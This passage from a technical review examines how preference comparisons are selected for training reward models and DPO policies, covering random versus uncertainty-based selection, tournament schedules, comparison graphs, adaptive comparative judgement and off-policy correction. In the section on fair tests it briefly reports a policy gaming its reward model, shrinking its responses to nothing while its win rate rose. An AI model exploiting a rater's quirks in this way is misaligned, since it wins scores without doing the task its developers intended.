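to the results of each algorithm, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. Extending the curves, they project that a million labels with their algorithm would match a billion with offline training. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, the number of offline labels has to rise slightly faster than the square of the number the new algorithm needs (the exponent is about 2.2). If the true exponent were 1.5, the saving at a million labels would be about 70-fold. The experiments can't settle which is right, because a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as they used.

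The measured gain calls for caution for other reasons too. The simulated rater that supplied the labels also judged the finished policies, though on 1,000 prompts kept out of training. The researchers developed each algorithm by trial and error, mention no repeat runs, and say they don't aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results. Even so, the experiment is the strongest evidence that selection can help a policy as it trains, because its random baseline drew from the same fresh responses.

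### Random choice holds up in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It compares random choice with a version of the combined rule from Muldrew and colleagues, using online DPO on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Several reward models and three sizes of GPT-5 served as judges. The researchers ran each combination of dataset, judge and model three times.

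Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations. Many of the differences were within the noise, but the results with GPT-5 judges were fairly consistent. On general instructions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on random pairs beat its starting version 53% to 58% of the time, depending on the size of the judge. With active selection, it won only 49% to 52% of the time, so training had barely improved it.

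The selection rule was also slower. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random choice. The extra time is hard to justify if a language model provides labels for less than a cent each, but it matters much less if human labels cost a dollar or more, provided that the rule reduces the number needed.

The active rule did better on one measure, the trained policies' average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, which the researchers used to check for lost general ability. When they used random pairs to train Gemma-2B to be harmless, accuracy fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection it barely changed. The drops varied greatly between runs. For the first judge, the numbers are consistent with two runs that lost little or nothing and one that lost roughly 30 points.

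But active selection didn't reliably prevent collapse. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than 5 points in seven cases with random pairs and in three with active selection. In one of those three, a Llama model lost 9.4 points on average with active selection but gained 1.1 with random pairs. Each combination was run only three times, so a single bad run can create or erase a difference of this size.

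The paper's rule, which it calls uncertainty-based, first chooses the prompts with the highest entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability across possible answers. A policy can have high entropy because there are many ways to begin a poem, and still predict accurately which of two poems a rater would prefer. The entropy estimate also adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in an answer, so it tends to favour prompts with long answers. From these prompts, the rule takes the pairs with the largest implicit reward margin, which are the ones the policy ranks most confidently, so it passes over the pairs whose order is most in doubt.

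The experiment is therefore good evidence against this rule in online DPO, but it provides little evidence about ensemble variance, BALD or D-optimal design. The paper lists its use of a single active method as a limitation. Shen and colleagues had already tested the largest-gap rule on reward models and found it did worse than D-optimal design.

### Why the results differ

Some of the negative results come from small candidate pools. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested ensemble disagreement on a simulated maze with labels from six people. Random choice did slightly better when 15 comparisons were picked from the 100 that one person had labelled, but disagreement did slightly better when the researchers pooled all 600. Disagreement was consistently better on the original dataset, which was far larger. *LEMUR* (2026), which also uses simulated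 control tasks, found a modest gain from choosing the most uncertain tenth of its candidates.

The table orders the tests of uncertainty and information rules by the number of candidate pairs for each label.

| Study | Candidate pairs per label | Result compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, one person's labels | 7 | Slightly worse |
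| Christiano and colleagues | 10 | Better on about three quarters of tasks |
| *LEMUR* | 10 | Modestly better |
| Gleave and Irving | 16 | No significant difference |
| Shen and colleagues, D-optimal rules | 20 to 160 | Better and steadier |
| Asghari and colleagues | 120 | Better, but with no separate figure for labels saved |
| *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, double Thompson sampling | 4,950 | About a tenth of the labels |

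The pattern is suggestive, but the studies with large pools also used simulated raters and, in most cases, newer methods. A rough calculation shows how the benefit depends on both pool size and the quality of the uncertainty estimate. Suppose the true value of a label follows a bell curve across pairs. With a perfect estimate, the pair chosen from 16 random candidates is on average 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical pair, and the pair chosen from 1,000 is 3.2 better. If the estimate has a correlation of only 0.36 with the true value, those advantages shrink to 0.6 and 1.2, so a weak estimate with 1,000 candidates is still worse than a perfect one with 16. Gleave and Irving found 0.36 as the highest correlation between disagreement and error, which is a related quantity.

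Better results from Melo and colleagues support this. They used human labels on Reddit summaries, as Gleave and Irving did, but their rule chose from the whole pool and gave extra weight to unfamiliar prompts. It needed 33% fewer labels than random choice. They think the earlier test failed partly because of poor uncertainty estimates and partly because its rule kept choosing similar comparisons.

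Disagreement among raters can also mislead a selection rule. *AERO* (2026) tries to avoid this by discarding pairs on which the heads' individual predictions are close to 50%, as measured by their average entropy, and then choosing a pair with high variance between heads. In the earlier example of five reward models, this would remove the known tie, which has an average entropy of 1 bit, but could keep the open question, which has 0.74 bits. However, heads that haven't learned to tell two answers apart will also predict 50%, so the filter could remove some of the pairs that most need a label.

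Whether choosing by uncertainty beats choosing at random also depends on how success is measured. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a slightly better reward model than random choice but a worse DPO policy.

The baselines also differ. Asghari and colleagues get their tenfold figure by comparing with offline training, where every response comes from the starting policy. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the random baseline already has fresh responses from the current policy. The paper suggests that these are informative enough that selection adds little. But the information-directed algorithm improved on a random choice of fresh responses, so this can't be true in general. Its advantage may depend on having a reward model. Asghari and colleagues also tried training the policy directly on the labels, as DPO does, and couldn't make it competitive.

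*Random Is Hard to Beat* also suggests that larger pretrained models need so little adjustment that any reasonable set of pairs will do. This would fit the gains that Muldrew and colleagues found with models of under a billion parameters, but not the gains with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy, so model size alone can't be the explanation.

The number of labels may matter more than the number of parameters. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels, while *Random Is Hard to Beat* used at least 10,000. On film reviews, the margin rule's advantage shrank from 6 points at 256 labels to 2 points at 768. On summaries, it grew from 1 point at 256 labels to 4 at 512, so it's unclear from these two tasks how large the advantage would be at 10,000.

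### What a fair test needs

Every method should get the same number of labels, including any used for a warm-up batch or for tuning. Methods should also be compared at several label totals, because their ranking can change as labels accumulate. For example, the infomax rule in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* would look excellent in a short test but mediocre in a longer one. A plot of performance against the number of labels shows such changes. It also shows how many labels a method saves, which is what a developer wants to know.

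Uncertainty-based and random selection should choose pairs from the same pool of responses. This is simple when the policy is fixed. When the policy is training, its responses depend on the pairs chosen earlier, so the two pools differ after the first update. The prompts, the number of responses per prompt and the sampling settings can still be the same. An experiment can also freeze the policy to measure the immediate value of selection, then let it train to include the effect on later responses.

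Random choice from that pool is the essential baseline, with the same reward model and training procedure as the active method. Even then, a gain over random pairs may come from something other than uncertainty. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes additional controls for a method that selects prompts on which several judges disagree. These prompts may have longer responses. They may also be harder, so one control group has the same distribution of initial scores but is chosen without regard to disagreement. If training on the control group produces just as much improvement, the benefit came from training on hard examples.

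The gains are often small, so each method needs several runs with different random seeds. In the harmlessness tests of *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the win rate typically had a standard deviation of about 0.03 between runs. With three runs of each method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.024. A real gain of 0.03, similar to those that Muldrew and colleagues found, would be hard to distinguish from chance. Eight runs of each method would reduce the standard error to 0.015. If some runs collapse, the number of collapses should be reported with the average.

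Finally, the evaluator should be different from the rater that supplied the labels. Shen and colleagues, Muldrew and colleagues, Asghari and colleagues and *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* all used the same model for both roles. This doesn't automatically favour active selection, since the random baseline learns from the same rater, but a rule whose pairs reveal the rater's quirks sooner will appear to learn faster. *Random Is Hard to Beat* reports an extreme case of a policy exploiting a quirk. During one run, Gemma-2B's responses shrank from an average of 206 characters to nothing, while its win rate according to the reward model rose from 50% to over 70%.

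The best-of-eight test of Zhao and Jun's greedy rule, described earlier, uses human labels and meets most of these conditions. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, which also reports the test, expresses each gain as a percentage of the competing reward model's own gain over picking an answer at random. This makes a small improvement on a weak baseline look larger. The test didn't train a policy, so it doesn't show whether the greedy rule's advantage in choosing among eight answers would persist if a policy were trained against the reward model.

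## How should many comparisons be arranged so that each adds something?

A pair that looks informative on its own can add little if earlier labels already provide the same information. Tournament organisers face a similar problem, since each match takes time and some results are predictable from earlier ones. Researchers can use tournament schedules to choose comparisons among the responses to one prompt, treating each response as a player and each comparison as a match.

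### Four schedules for eight responses

A round-robin compares every response with every other, which takes 28 comparisons for eight responses. Because each response is compared with all the others, it is fair to rank them by number of wins.

A knockout among eight responses drops every loser and finds a winner in seven comparisons. If raters never make mistakes, the winner is the best response. But the losing finalist may not be the second best, because the second-best response could have met the winner in the first round. Finding the second best takes two more comparisons among the three responses that lost to the winner. Knockouts are also sensitive to noise. If the best response beats each opponent 73% of the time, it wins all three matches only 39% of the time.

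A Swiss tournament keeps every response in every round. The first round pairs responses at random, and each later round pairs responses with the same number of wins, or as close to it as possible. With eight responses, three rounds take 12 comparisons and leave one response with three wins, three with two, three with one and one with none. If raters make no mistakes, the response with three wins is the best and the one with none is the worst. A developer who only wants those two, for example to make a high-contrast pair for DPO, can find them in 10 comparisons, including the first round, by then running one knockout among the four first-round winners and another among the four losers.

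Sorting algorithms are designed to find the full order of the responses. Merge sort, for example, orders small groups and then combines them by repeatedly comparing the best response left in each. It needs at most 17 comparisons for eight responses. No method can guarantee fewer than 16, because there are 40,320 possible orders and 15 comparisons with two possible outcomes can distinguish only 32,768. Sorting saves labels by inferring some results from others. If A beat B and B beat C, it never compares A with C. But one wrong label can then misplace several responses, and if each label is right 90% of the time, all 17 are right only 17% of the time.

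| Schedule | Comparisons | What it estimates well |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | The winner, if raters seldom make mistakes |
| Swiss, three rounds | 12 | The best, the worst and rough groups between them |
| Merge sort | At most 17 | The full order, if raters seldom make mistakes |
| Round-robin | 28 | All the scores, about equally well |

None of these schedules guarantees usable scores after one pass. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) cites a classical result that the best-fitting scores are finite only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. No chain of wins leads to a response that has never lost, so its fitted score rises without limit. Developers therefore need repeated comparisons or a penalty on extreme scores.

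### The comparison graph

A graph with a dot for each response and a line for each comparison shows how well a schedule measures the scores. If the dots split into two groups with no line between them, the labels can't show how the scores in one group compare with those in the other.

When scores are close, one comparison carries information of 1/4, so the estimated gap between the two responses has a variance of 4. If A and C have each met only B, the gap between A and C is the sum of two separate estimates and has a variance of 8. If a second, separate route also joins A and C, the information from the two routes adds up. Electrical resistors in series and in parallel follow the same rules, so each comparison can stand for a one-ohm resistor:

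variance of an estimated score difference = 4 × effective resistance

The effective resistance is the resistance a meter would measure between the two dots with the whole network connected. In a chain of eight responses, seven resistors separate the two ends, so the variance is 28. In a star, where one central response is compared with each of the other seven, two resistors separate any two outer responses (the leaves), so the variance is 8.

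These figures are large-sample approximations. If raters repeat every comparison 100 times, using 700 labels in each arrangement, the variance falls to 0.28 for the ends of the chain and 0.08 for two leaves of the star. The standard errors are then about 0.53 and 0.28, respectively.

The table adds two more arrangements. A barbell is two round-robins of four responses each, linked by a single comparison. In a cube, each response is a corner and is compared with the three corners next to it, a pattern that a three-round Swiss tournament can produce. The last two columns are for 28 labels spread evenly over the comparisons in each arrangement.

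| Arrangement | Comparisons in one pass | Largest variance, one pass | Largest variance, 28 labels | Average variance, 28 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 7 | 28 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Barbell | 13 | 8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Star | 7 | 8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Cube | 12 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The cube does almost as well as the round-robin with fewer than half the distinct pairs. The barbell does badly because all its information about the gap between the two groups comes from one comparison.

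Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved how such bottlenecks affect larger sets. With d items and n labels, the total squared error of the scores is at best proportional to d²/n. An upper bound on the error is proportional to

d / (λ₂n)

where λ₂, the spectral gap, is small when only a few comparisons connect large parts of the graph. Round-robins and stars achieve the best rate. So do expanders, sparse graphs in which every large group has many links to the rest. For chains, cycles and barbells, the worst-case error is at least proportional to d³/n. Doubling the number of items therefore takes four times as many labels to keep the total error constant in a good graph, and at least eight times as many in a chain. Shah and colleagues recommend a sparse expander when labels are limited, because a round-robin of 100 items already needs 4,950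 comparisons.

The spectral gap is one number for the whole graph, so one poorly connected item can make every estimate look bad. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) argues that most bounds based on it miss the correct error rates, and that effective resistance is the relevant quantity. Han, Luo and Xu use both. They show that the error in the estimated gap between two of d items is, with high probability, at most a constant times

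√(R log d) + (log d)² / λ₂

where R is the effective resistance between them and λ₂ now counts comparisons instead of shares of the total. The bound covers all pairs at once and doesn't require every item to have a similar number of comparisons. It does require the graph to be well connected overall.

These results also assume that the true scores stay within a limited range. A comparison's variance is 1 / (p(1 − p)), which grows quickly as the outcome becomes predictable. Suppose each of eight responses scores 3 points more than the next. In a chain, the variance is about 22 between neighbours and about 155 between the best and worst responses. In a star centred on the fourth-best response, the best and worst are 9 and 12 points from the centre, and the variance between them is about 171,000. This is why the D-optimal designs described earlier shrink to comparisons between neighbours as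 the scores spread out. Kahle and colleagues prove that any D-optimal design with the fewest possible distinct pairs must be a chain. Sorting automatically includes the useful comparisons, because it can't establish the order of two neighbours without comparing them.

The star, which results from comparing every response with one reference answer, also relies heavily on the Bradley-Terry model. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) considers a weaker assumption, called noisy sorting, in which the better item wins with the same probability however much better it is. Under this assumption, two responses that each beat the reference answer 75% of the time can't be ranked against each other, however many labels the developer buys.

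### Adaptive pairing and its reliability estimate

The best schedule depends on the scores, so it makes sense to choose later matches using earlier results. A 2005 design by Glickman and Jensen does this for the Bradley-Terry model. Guo and colleagues note that this design's objective is KL divergence, which here measures how much the results are expected to change the estimated strengths.

Education researchers have tested the idea on people through adaptive comparative judgement, in which examiners compare pieces of student work instead of marking each one. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes a trial with about 350 design portfolios. Twenty-eight judges made 3,416 comparisons, under 6% of the 61,075 possible pairs. After four Swiss rounds, the software paired portfolios whose estimated scores were about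 0.67 apart, so the stronger one should win two times in three. Such a pair gives about 90% as much information as an evenly matched one. The judges found the choices manageable.

The trial reported a reliability of 0.95, using a statistic called scale separation reliability:

reliability = 1 − (average squared error of the scores / variance of the estimated scores)

The estimated scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical error of 0.67, which gives a reliability of 0.95. However, the standard deviation and the error come from the same fitted model, and adaptive pairing can distort both. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 even from random data.

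*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) used real English essays. The adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97, while a round-robin among a subset of the essays gave 0.82 and a separate study with non-adaptive pairing gave 0.70. Yet the non-adaptive scores agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks.

Hamilton and Tawn (2024) explain the inflation in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*. When raters compare two strong essays, they must pick one, and the model scores it as having beaten a strong opponent. Comparing the same pair many times would correct the exaggeration, but adaptive studies collect too few labels per pair for that. The same thing happens when all the items are equally good. In a three-round Swiss tournament among eight identical responses, one response still wins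 all three comparisons, the last against another unbeaten response. A random schedule also produces one such response on average, but its opponents look weaker, so its estimated score is less extreme.

In the adaptive essay study, the estimated scores had a standard deviation of 4.65, compared with 1.52 when all the studies were combined. If the typical error were 0.8 in both cases, the reliability formula would give 0.97 and 0.72, respectively.

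Hamilton and Tawn reduced the problem with a penalty that acts as if every pair had been compared a small number of extra times, with the wins split evenly. It lowered the standard deviation under adaptive pairing to 1.91, or to 1.43 with a stronger setting. The stronger setting matched the combined data better but shrank the scores from random pairing too much, so the right penalty depends on how adaptive the schedule was.

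Supporters of adaptive pairing had objected that Bramley's first simulations didn't resemble real assessments, which prompted the essay study. Researchers at the company that ran the software also investigated, and recommended pairing work with scores 1.5 to 2.5 apart and waiting at least 12 to 15 rounds before trusting the reliability figure. This loses some of the benefit of adaptive pairing, since pairs 1.5 apart provide only 60% as much information as tied pairs, and pairs 2.5 apart only 28%. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 with at least 15 rounds was sensible, but asked whether adaptivity was worth the trouble when random pairing is safe and only somewhat slower. In the company's simulations, adaptive pairing with expert judges reached a high true reliability 10 rounds sooner than random pairing.

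A safer check is to have separate groups of judges rate the same work and see whether their scores agree. This is split-halves reliability, which Kinnear, Jones and Davies describe in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* as the other widely used estimate. In one study of International Baccalaureate essays that Kimbell discusses, scale separation reliability was 0.95, but the scores from the two teams of judges had a correlation of only 0.64. Since reliability can look high even when separate groups disagree, developers should test a reward model on random pairs that the selection rule didn't choose, and not rely on the model's own confidence.

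### Public chatbot rankings

Chatbot rankings resemble sports leagues more closely than reward modelling does, because each chatbot has one score and takes part in thousands of comparisons. The public voting site described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) uses an active sampling rule to decide which two models a visitor sees. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) gives a version of the rule for improving the estimate of one chosen model. It picks the opponent with the largest

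√(V/N) − √(V/(N + 1))

where N is the number of votes on the pair so far and V is the estimated variance of the score difference. This approximates how much one more vote would reduce the standard error. If V is the same for two pairs, one with 100 votes scores eight times as high as one with 400, so the rule mostly fills gaps in the data. It scores each pair separately and doesn't calculate how a vote would affect the chosen model's overall uncertainty.

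*Chatbot Arena* tested the rule by fitting scores to 213,576 past votes and simulating new votes from those scores. This can show whether the rule reduces error when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, but not how well it works when voters depart from the model.

If the aim is only to identify the best chatbot, the sampling can be more selective. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) tests a rule that, 90% of the time, chooses a pair with at least one model that might still be the best, and otherwise chooses from all pairs. The data were enough to certify the best model in 52% of trials, compared with 38% under uniform sampling. To correct for the uneven sampling, the analysis gives more weight to votes on pairs that the rule was unlikely to choose. This correction works only if every pair has some chance of selection, which the random 10% ensures.

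### From players to features

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) reports that education researchers suggest about 10 comparisons per item for reliable scores. A prompt with eight responses would then need 40 comparisons, since each comparison covers two responses. At a dollar per comparison, 10,000 such prompts would cost $400,000. Reward models can work with far fewer comparisons per prompt because they compute scores from features that many responses share.

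If raters compare one pair of recipes and one pair of tax answers, the comparison graph has two separate pieces. But if friendliness contributes to the score in both, each label helps to estimate the weight on friendliness. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, show that with shared features, the feature differences must cover every direction in which the weights could vary, but the graph need not be connected. Even full coverage doesn't guarantee finite estimates, because if some set of weights predicts every label correctly, scaling up those weights always improves the fit.

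The schedule of comparisons within a single prompt therefore matters less for a reward model than for a sports league. Comparing every pair of eight recipes takes 28 labels and would measure those recipes well, but spreading the 28 labels over 28 prompts would usually cover more features. The exception is a prompt that involves a quality found in no other prompt, such as whether a chess puzzle has a unique solution.

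Comparisons on one prompt help score answers to another only if what the reward model learns generalises between them. If raters value friendliness in recipes but dislike it in tax advice, a model with one weight for friendliness will be wrong about both. Scores for different prompts may also have different baselines, which can't be detected by comparing answers to the same prompt.

Cross-prompt comparisons would test both directly. In the simulations by Shen and colleagues, reward models generally learned faster when these comparisons were allowed. They also create contrasts that don't exist within a prompt, such as a difference in topic, but part of this information doesn't help improve the policy. For example, a label that shows whether raters prefer cooking answers to tax answers helps to estimate the weight on topic, which can't affect the choice between two recipes. A D-optimal rule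 would still count that label as informative, whereas the criterion that Han, Goyal and Ma derived for DPO would not, because it weights each error by how much the policy's responses to the same prompt vary.

### Ranking several responses at once

A rater can also rank several responses, which produces a full round-robin without judging each pair separately. A ranking of four gives six pairs, and a ranking of eight gives 28. These pairs aren't independent, because if the rater ranks A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C follows automatically. In a ranking of eight, a rater who misreads A and puts it last gets up to seven pairs wrong.

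The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. It supposes that the rater picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on, choosing each response with a probability proportional to exp(score). If the K responses are about equally good, adding up the Fisher information from each choice shows that a full ranking is worth

2 × (K − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K))

independent comparisons.

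| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Equivalent independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 28 | 10.6 |

Treating the 28 pairs from a ranking of eight responses as independent would make the standard errors about 1.6 times too small. It would also give that prompt 28 times the influence of a prompt with one pair, though it provides less than 11 times the information. Developers can divide each ranking's loss by its number of pairs, or fit the Plackett-Luce model directly. They should also keep all the pairs from one ranking together in either the training data or the test data, because otherwise the model can predict some test labels from the training labels.

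Rankings can still save effort. Ranking eight responses provides as much information as 10.6 separate comparisons, which would require reading about 21 responses. Asking only for the best of eight saves much less. By the same calculation, it is worth 1.75 comparisons, and it would be worth less than two however many responses the rater saw. Shah and colleagues likewise prove that choosing from a larger set reduces the error by a constant factor but doesn't change how the error depends on the number of items and labels. They also cite advice from psychology to compare no more than seven options at a time, because people can keep only so much information in mind.

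### Redundant batches

When a rule scores each pair separately, the highest-scoring pairs often resemble one another. If the reward model's estimate of how much raters value friendliness is uncertain, every pair that contrasts friendliness with accuracy gets a high score. The first label removes much of that uncertainty, but the rule has already filled the batch with similar pairs.

Greedy log-determinant selection avoids this by updating the scores after each choice, before any labels arrive. It picks the pair that would most increase the determinant of M, the total Fisher information, then adds that pair's expected information to M and repeats. Choosing a pair with feature difference z multiplies the determinant by

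1 + p(1 − p) zᵀM⁻¹z

This factor shrinks when the batch already measures the same contrast. The table uses the accuracy and friendliness example again, with 0.1 added to each diagonal entry of M and a near-copy of the trade-off pair included among the candidates.

| Feature difference | Total information | Factor for first choice | Factor for second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 2.0 | 21 | Already chosen |
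| (1.9, −1.9) | 1.8 | 19 | 1.9 |
| (1.2, 1.2) | 0.22 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Choosing the two highest-scoring pairs would fill the batch with the trade-off pair and its near-copy. The greedy rule instead chooses (1.2, 1.2) second, although that pair has only an eighth as much total information as the near-copy. This result depends on the number added to the diagonal. If it were 1 instead of 0.1, the rule would choose the near-copy, by 1.6 to 1.2, because the larger number acts as a prior belief that the sum of the weights is already fairly well known.

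Finding the best possible batch is computationally intractable, but the log-determinant has diminishing returns, meaning that a pair adds no more to a batch than it would to any subset of that batch. Guo and colleagues use a classical theorem about such functions to guarantee that the greedy batch achieves at least 63% of the largest possible gain in the log-determinant. The guarantee doesn't cover reward accuracy, and with the logistic model it assumes the current estimate of p is correct.

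The greedy method scores every remaining pair after each choice, which is slow when there are many pairs. Guo and colleagues avoid most of this scoring by transforming each item's features once, so that a pair's score becomes the squared distance between two transformed items. With 100 million candidate pairs and 400 features, their fastest version finished in under an hour, while the ordinary greedy algorithm would have taken more than 10 days.

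*BatchBALD* (2019) makes a similar correction to BALD, the rule that scores pairs by mutual information. It measures how much all the labels in a batch would together reveal about the model. In the earlier example of five reward models that predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, one label on the open question gives 0.26 bits. BALD would score two labels on that question at 0.52 bits, but together they give only 0.44, because the second adds 0.18. If the models' disagreements about another pair are unrelated to their disagreements about this one, and a label on that other pair gives 0.20 bits on its own, the other pair is the better second choice.

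BatchBALD produced more varied batches than BALD and reduced the number of labels and retraining rounds, but it required more computation. An exact calculation has to consider every combination of choices the raters could make, which means 1,024 combinations for 10 pairs and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, introduced an approximation, Large BatchBALD, that is much faster for large batches. They tested it on image and text classification, where each label belongs to a single example rather than a pair, so their results don't show how many preference labels it would save.

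Melo and colleagues avoid joint calculations by adding a term to each pair's mutual information for the entropy of the labelled prompts in the language model's feature space. Entropy here measures how widely the prompts are spread out, so a prompt unlike those already labelled gets a larger bonus. If a batch already contains 20 recipe prompts, another recipe gets a small bonus and a question about property law gets a large one, even if BALD scores them equally.

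The entropy term takes little compute and doesn't depend on the reward model's uncertainty estimates, which are often poor. But it is calculated from prompts, while redundancy depends on how the two responses in each pair differ. A pair from a recipe prompt and a pair from a legal prompt may both teach the model about friendliness, whereas two pairs of recipes may teach it different things, one about safety and the other about clarity. The log-determinant would capture the overlap in the first case and the difference in the second, if the reward model's features represent those qualities.

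### Batch size and refitting

Choosing a varied batch removes redundancy that can be predicted before labeling, but the choice can't take the batch's labels into account. Each refit changes the estimates of p and the network's features, so pairs chosen earlier may no longer be the best ones. Rules that drop pairs whose order is settled, like the one from Zhao and Jun, also need the raters' labels.

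This may explain why the D-optimal rules in the study by Shen and colleagues did better with smaller batches. But smaller batches require more frequent training, and raters may have to wait for the next pairs. One compromise is to start with small batches, when each refit changes the estimates most, and enlarge them as the estimates settle. A developer who starts with a batch of 100 labels and doubles the size each time would use a budget of 10,000 labels in seven batches, compared with 100 batches of 100. If labels arrive weekly and the contract lasts six weeks, the developer gets about six refits anyway, so the variety within each batch matters more.

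Including some random pairs protects against mistakes in the scores. Jayasinghe and colleagues do this when ranking student work because their proof that the estimates converge requires it. In their simulations, choosing the pair with the highest entropy gave the best rankings at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise levels, a rule designed to increase the spread of the scores relative to their uncertainty did better. The best rule may therefore depend on how often raters disagree.

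## Should the answers come from the model being trained or from many models?

A selection rule can only choose among the responses in the candidate pool, so it matters which models wrote them. In an on-policy pair, both responses come from the current version of the policy, the model being trained. Off-policy pairs come from other sources, such as an earlier version of the policy, a stronger model or a mixture of many models. On-policy pairs train the reward model on the kind of answer it will score next. Other models can supply content and mistakes that the policy would rarely produce.

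### When the policy leaves the labelled answers behind

Suppose that raters like longer answers up to a point. Let the true reward be 4x − x², where x is the length in hundreds of words, so that it peaks at 200 words. The starting policy rarely writes more than 100 words, and the reward model has a single weight, which it multiplies by length. On these short answers, an extra hundred words raises the true reward by about 3 points on average, so the fitted weight is about 3. The policy then learns to write longer answers. Once its answers reach 300 words, another hundred words would lower the true reward by 3 points, but the reward model would still add about 3. More labels on short answers would not correct this error, because they would only make the estimate of the weight more precise.

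Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the general argument. Imagine unlimited labels on pairs from the starting policy, and let R₁ be the reward model that fits them best. Let R₂ be the one that would best fit pairs from the current policy. By definition,

loss of R₁ on current pairs ≥ loss of R₂ on current pairs

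The two losses are guaranteed to be equal only before the policy changes. After that, the policy trains on scores from a reward model that may no longer be the best one for its answers. Training can therefore produce a suboptimal policy, no matter how many labels the developers bought at the start.

The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters matches the raters exactly. With enough labels, a reward model that could represent 4x − x² would learn the whole curve, even from short answers, but with a limited number of labels its predictions for long answers would still be poor.

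The direct remedy is to label new answers as the policy changes. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes this as standard practice and cites Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant and Meta's Llama 2 (2023) as early examples. The *RewardBench 2* benchmark paper (2025) cites Llama 3 as an example of developers retraining the reward model as the policy improved.

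Ackermann and colleagues try to avoid the cost of new labels by reusing the old ones. Their method, importance weighting, counts a labelled pair more heavily if the current policy is more likely to write it than the starting policy was:

weight = (current chance of A / starting chance of A) × (current chance of B / starting chance of B)

If the current policy is three times as likely to write A and half as likely to write B, the pair counts 1.5 times. In the length example, the few long labelled answers would dominate the fit, and the weight on length would turn negative.

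Those few answers limit how accurate the repair can be. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the error that is proportional to the largest weight and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. If the largest weight is ten times as big, keeping the same bound takes about a hundred times as many labels.

With text, the weights quickly become unmanageably large. If the current policy makes every word in a pair of 50-word summaries 20% more likely than the starting policy did, the pair's weight is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million. To shrink the weights, Ackermann and colleagues raise each one to the power 0.001, which turns 83 million into 1.02.

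They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using a strong reward model as both the simulated rater and the judge. After every 100,000 training samples, they refitted the learned reward model with new weights and began measuring KL divergence from the latest policy instead of the original one. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy trained in the ordinary way with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, won 63% of comparisons with the reference summaries. With the new method, it won 74%, averaged over three runs. On chatbot prompts, the gains were 3 to 4 points.

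Most of the improvement may come from the change to the KL penalty. In a separate single-run test, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two, so the reweighted reward model added 1 to 4 points, which is close to the variation between repeated runs. Raising the weights to the power 0.03, which makes them count for more, did no better than using a power of 0.001. The experiments therefore give little evidence that importance weighting can replace new labels in language tasks. Importance weighting also requires the starting policy's probability for every labelled response, which developers may not have if the responses came from many models.

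### What other models add

If a policy already behaves well on some kind of request, its answers give the reward model no examples of bad behaviour to learn from. *RewardBench 2* needed wrong answers to harmful requests, such as one for instructions to build a tattoo gun at home. Nearly all recent models handled these requests properly, so it added older and deliberately unsafe models and used special prompts to make others misbehave. If an on-policy pool contained eight refusals, a rater could only say which was better worded, and the reward model wouldn't learn from those labels that giving the instructions is worse than refusing.

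Using many models also reduces the number of near-duplicates, because the models differ in knowledge, style and ability. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) compared PRISM, where the first answers in each conversation come from a pool of 21 models, with a dataset in which one model writes all four answers to a prompt. The paper found it much harder to identify what distinguished the pairs in the single-model dataset, probably because the differences were subtler.

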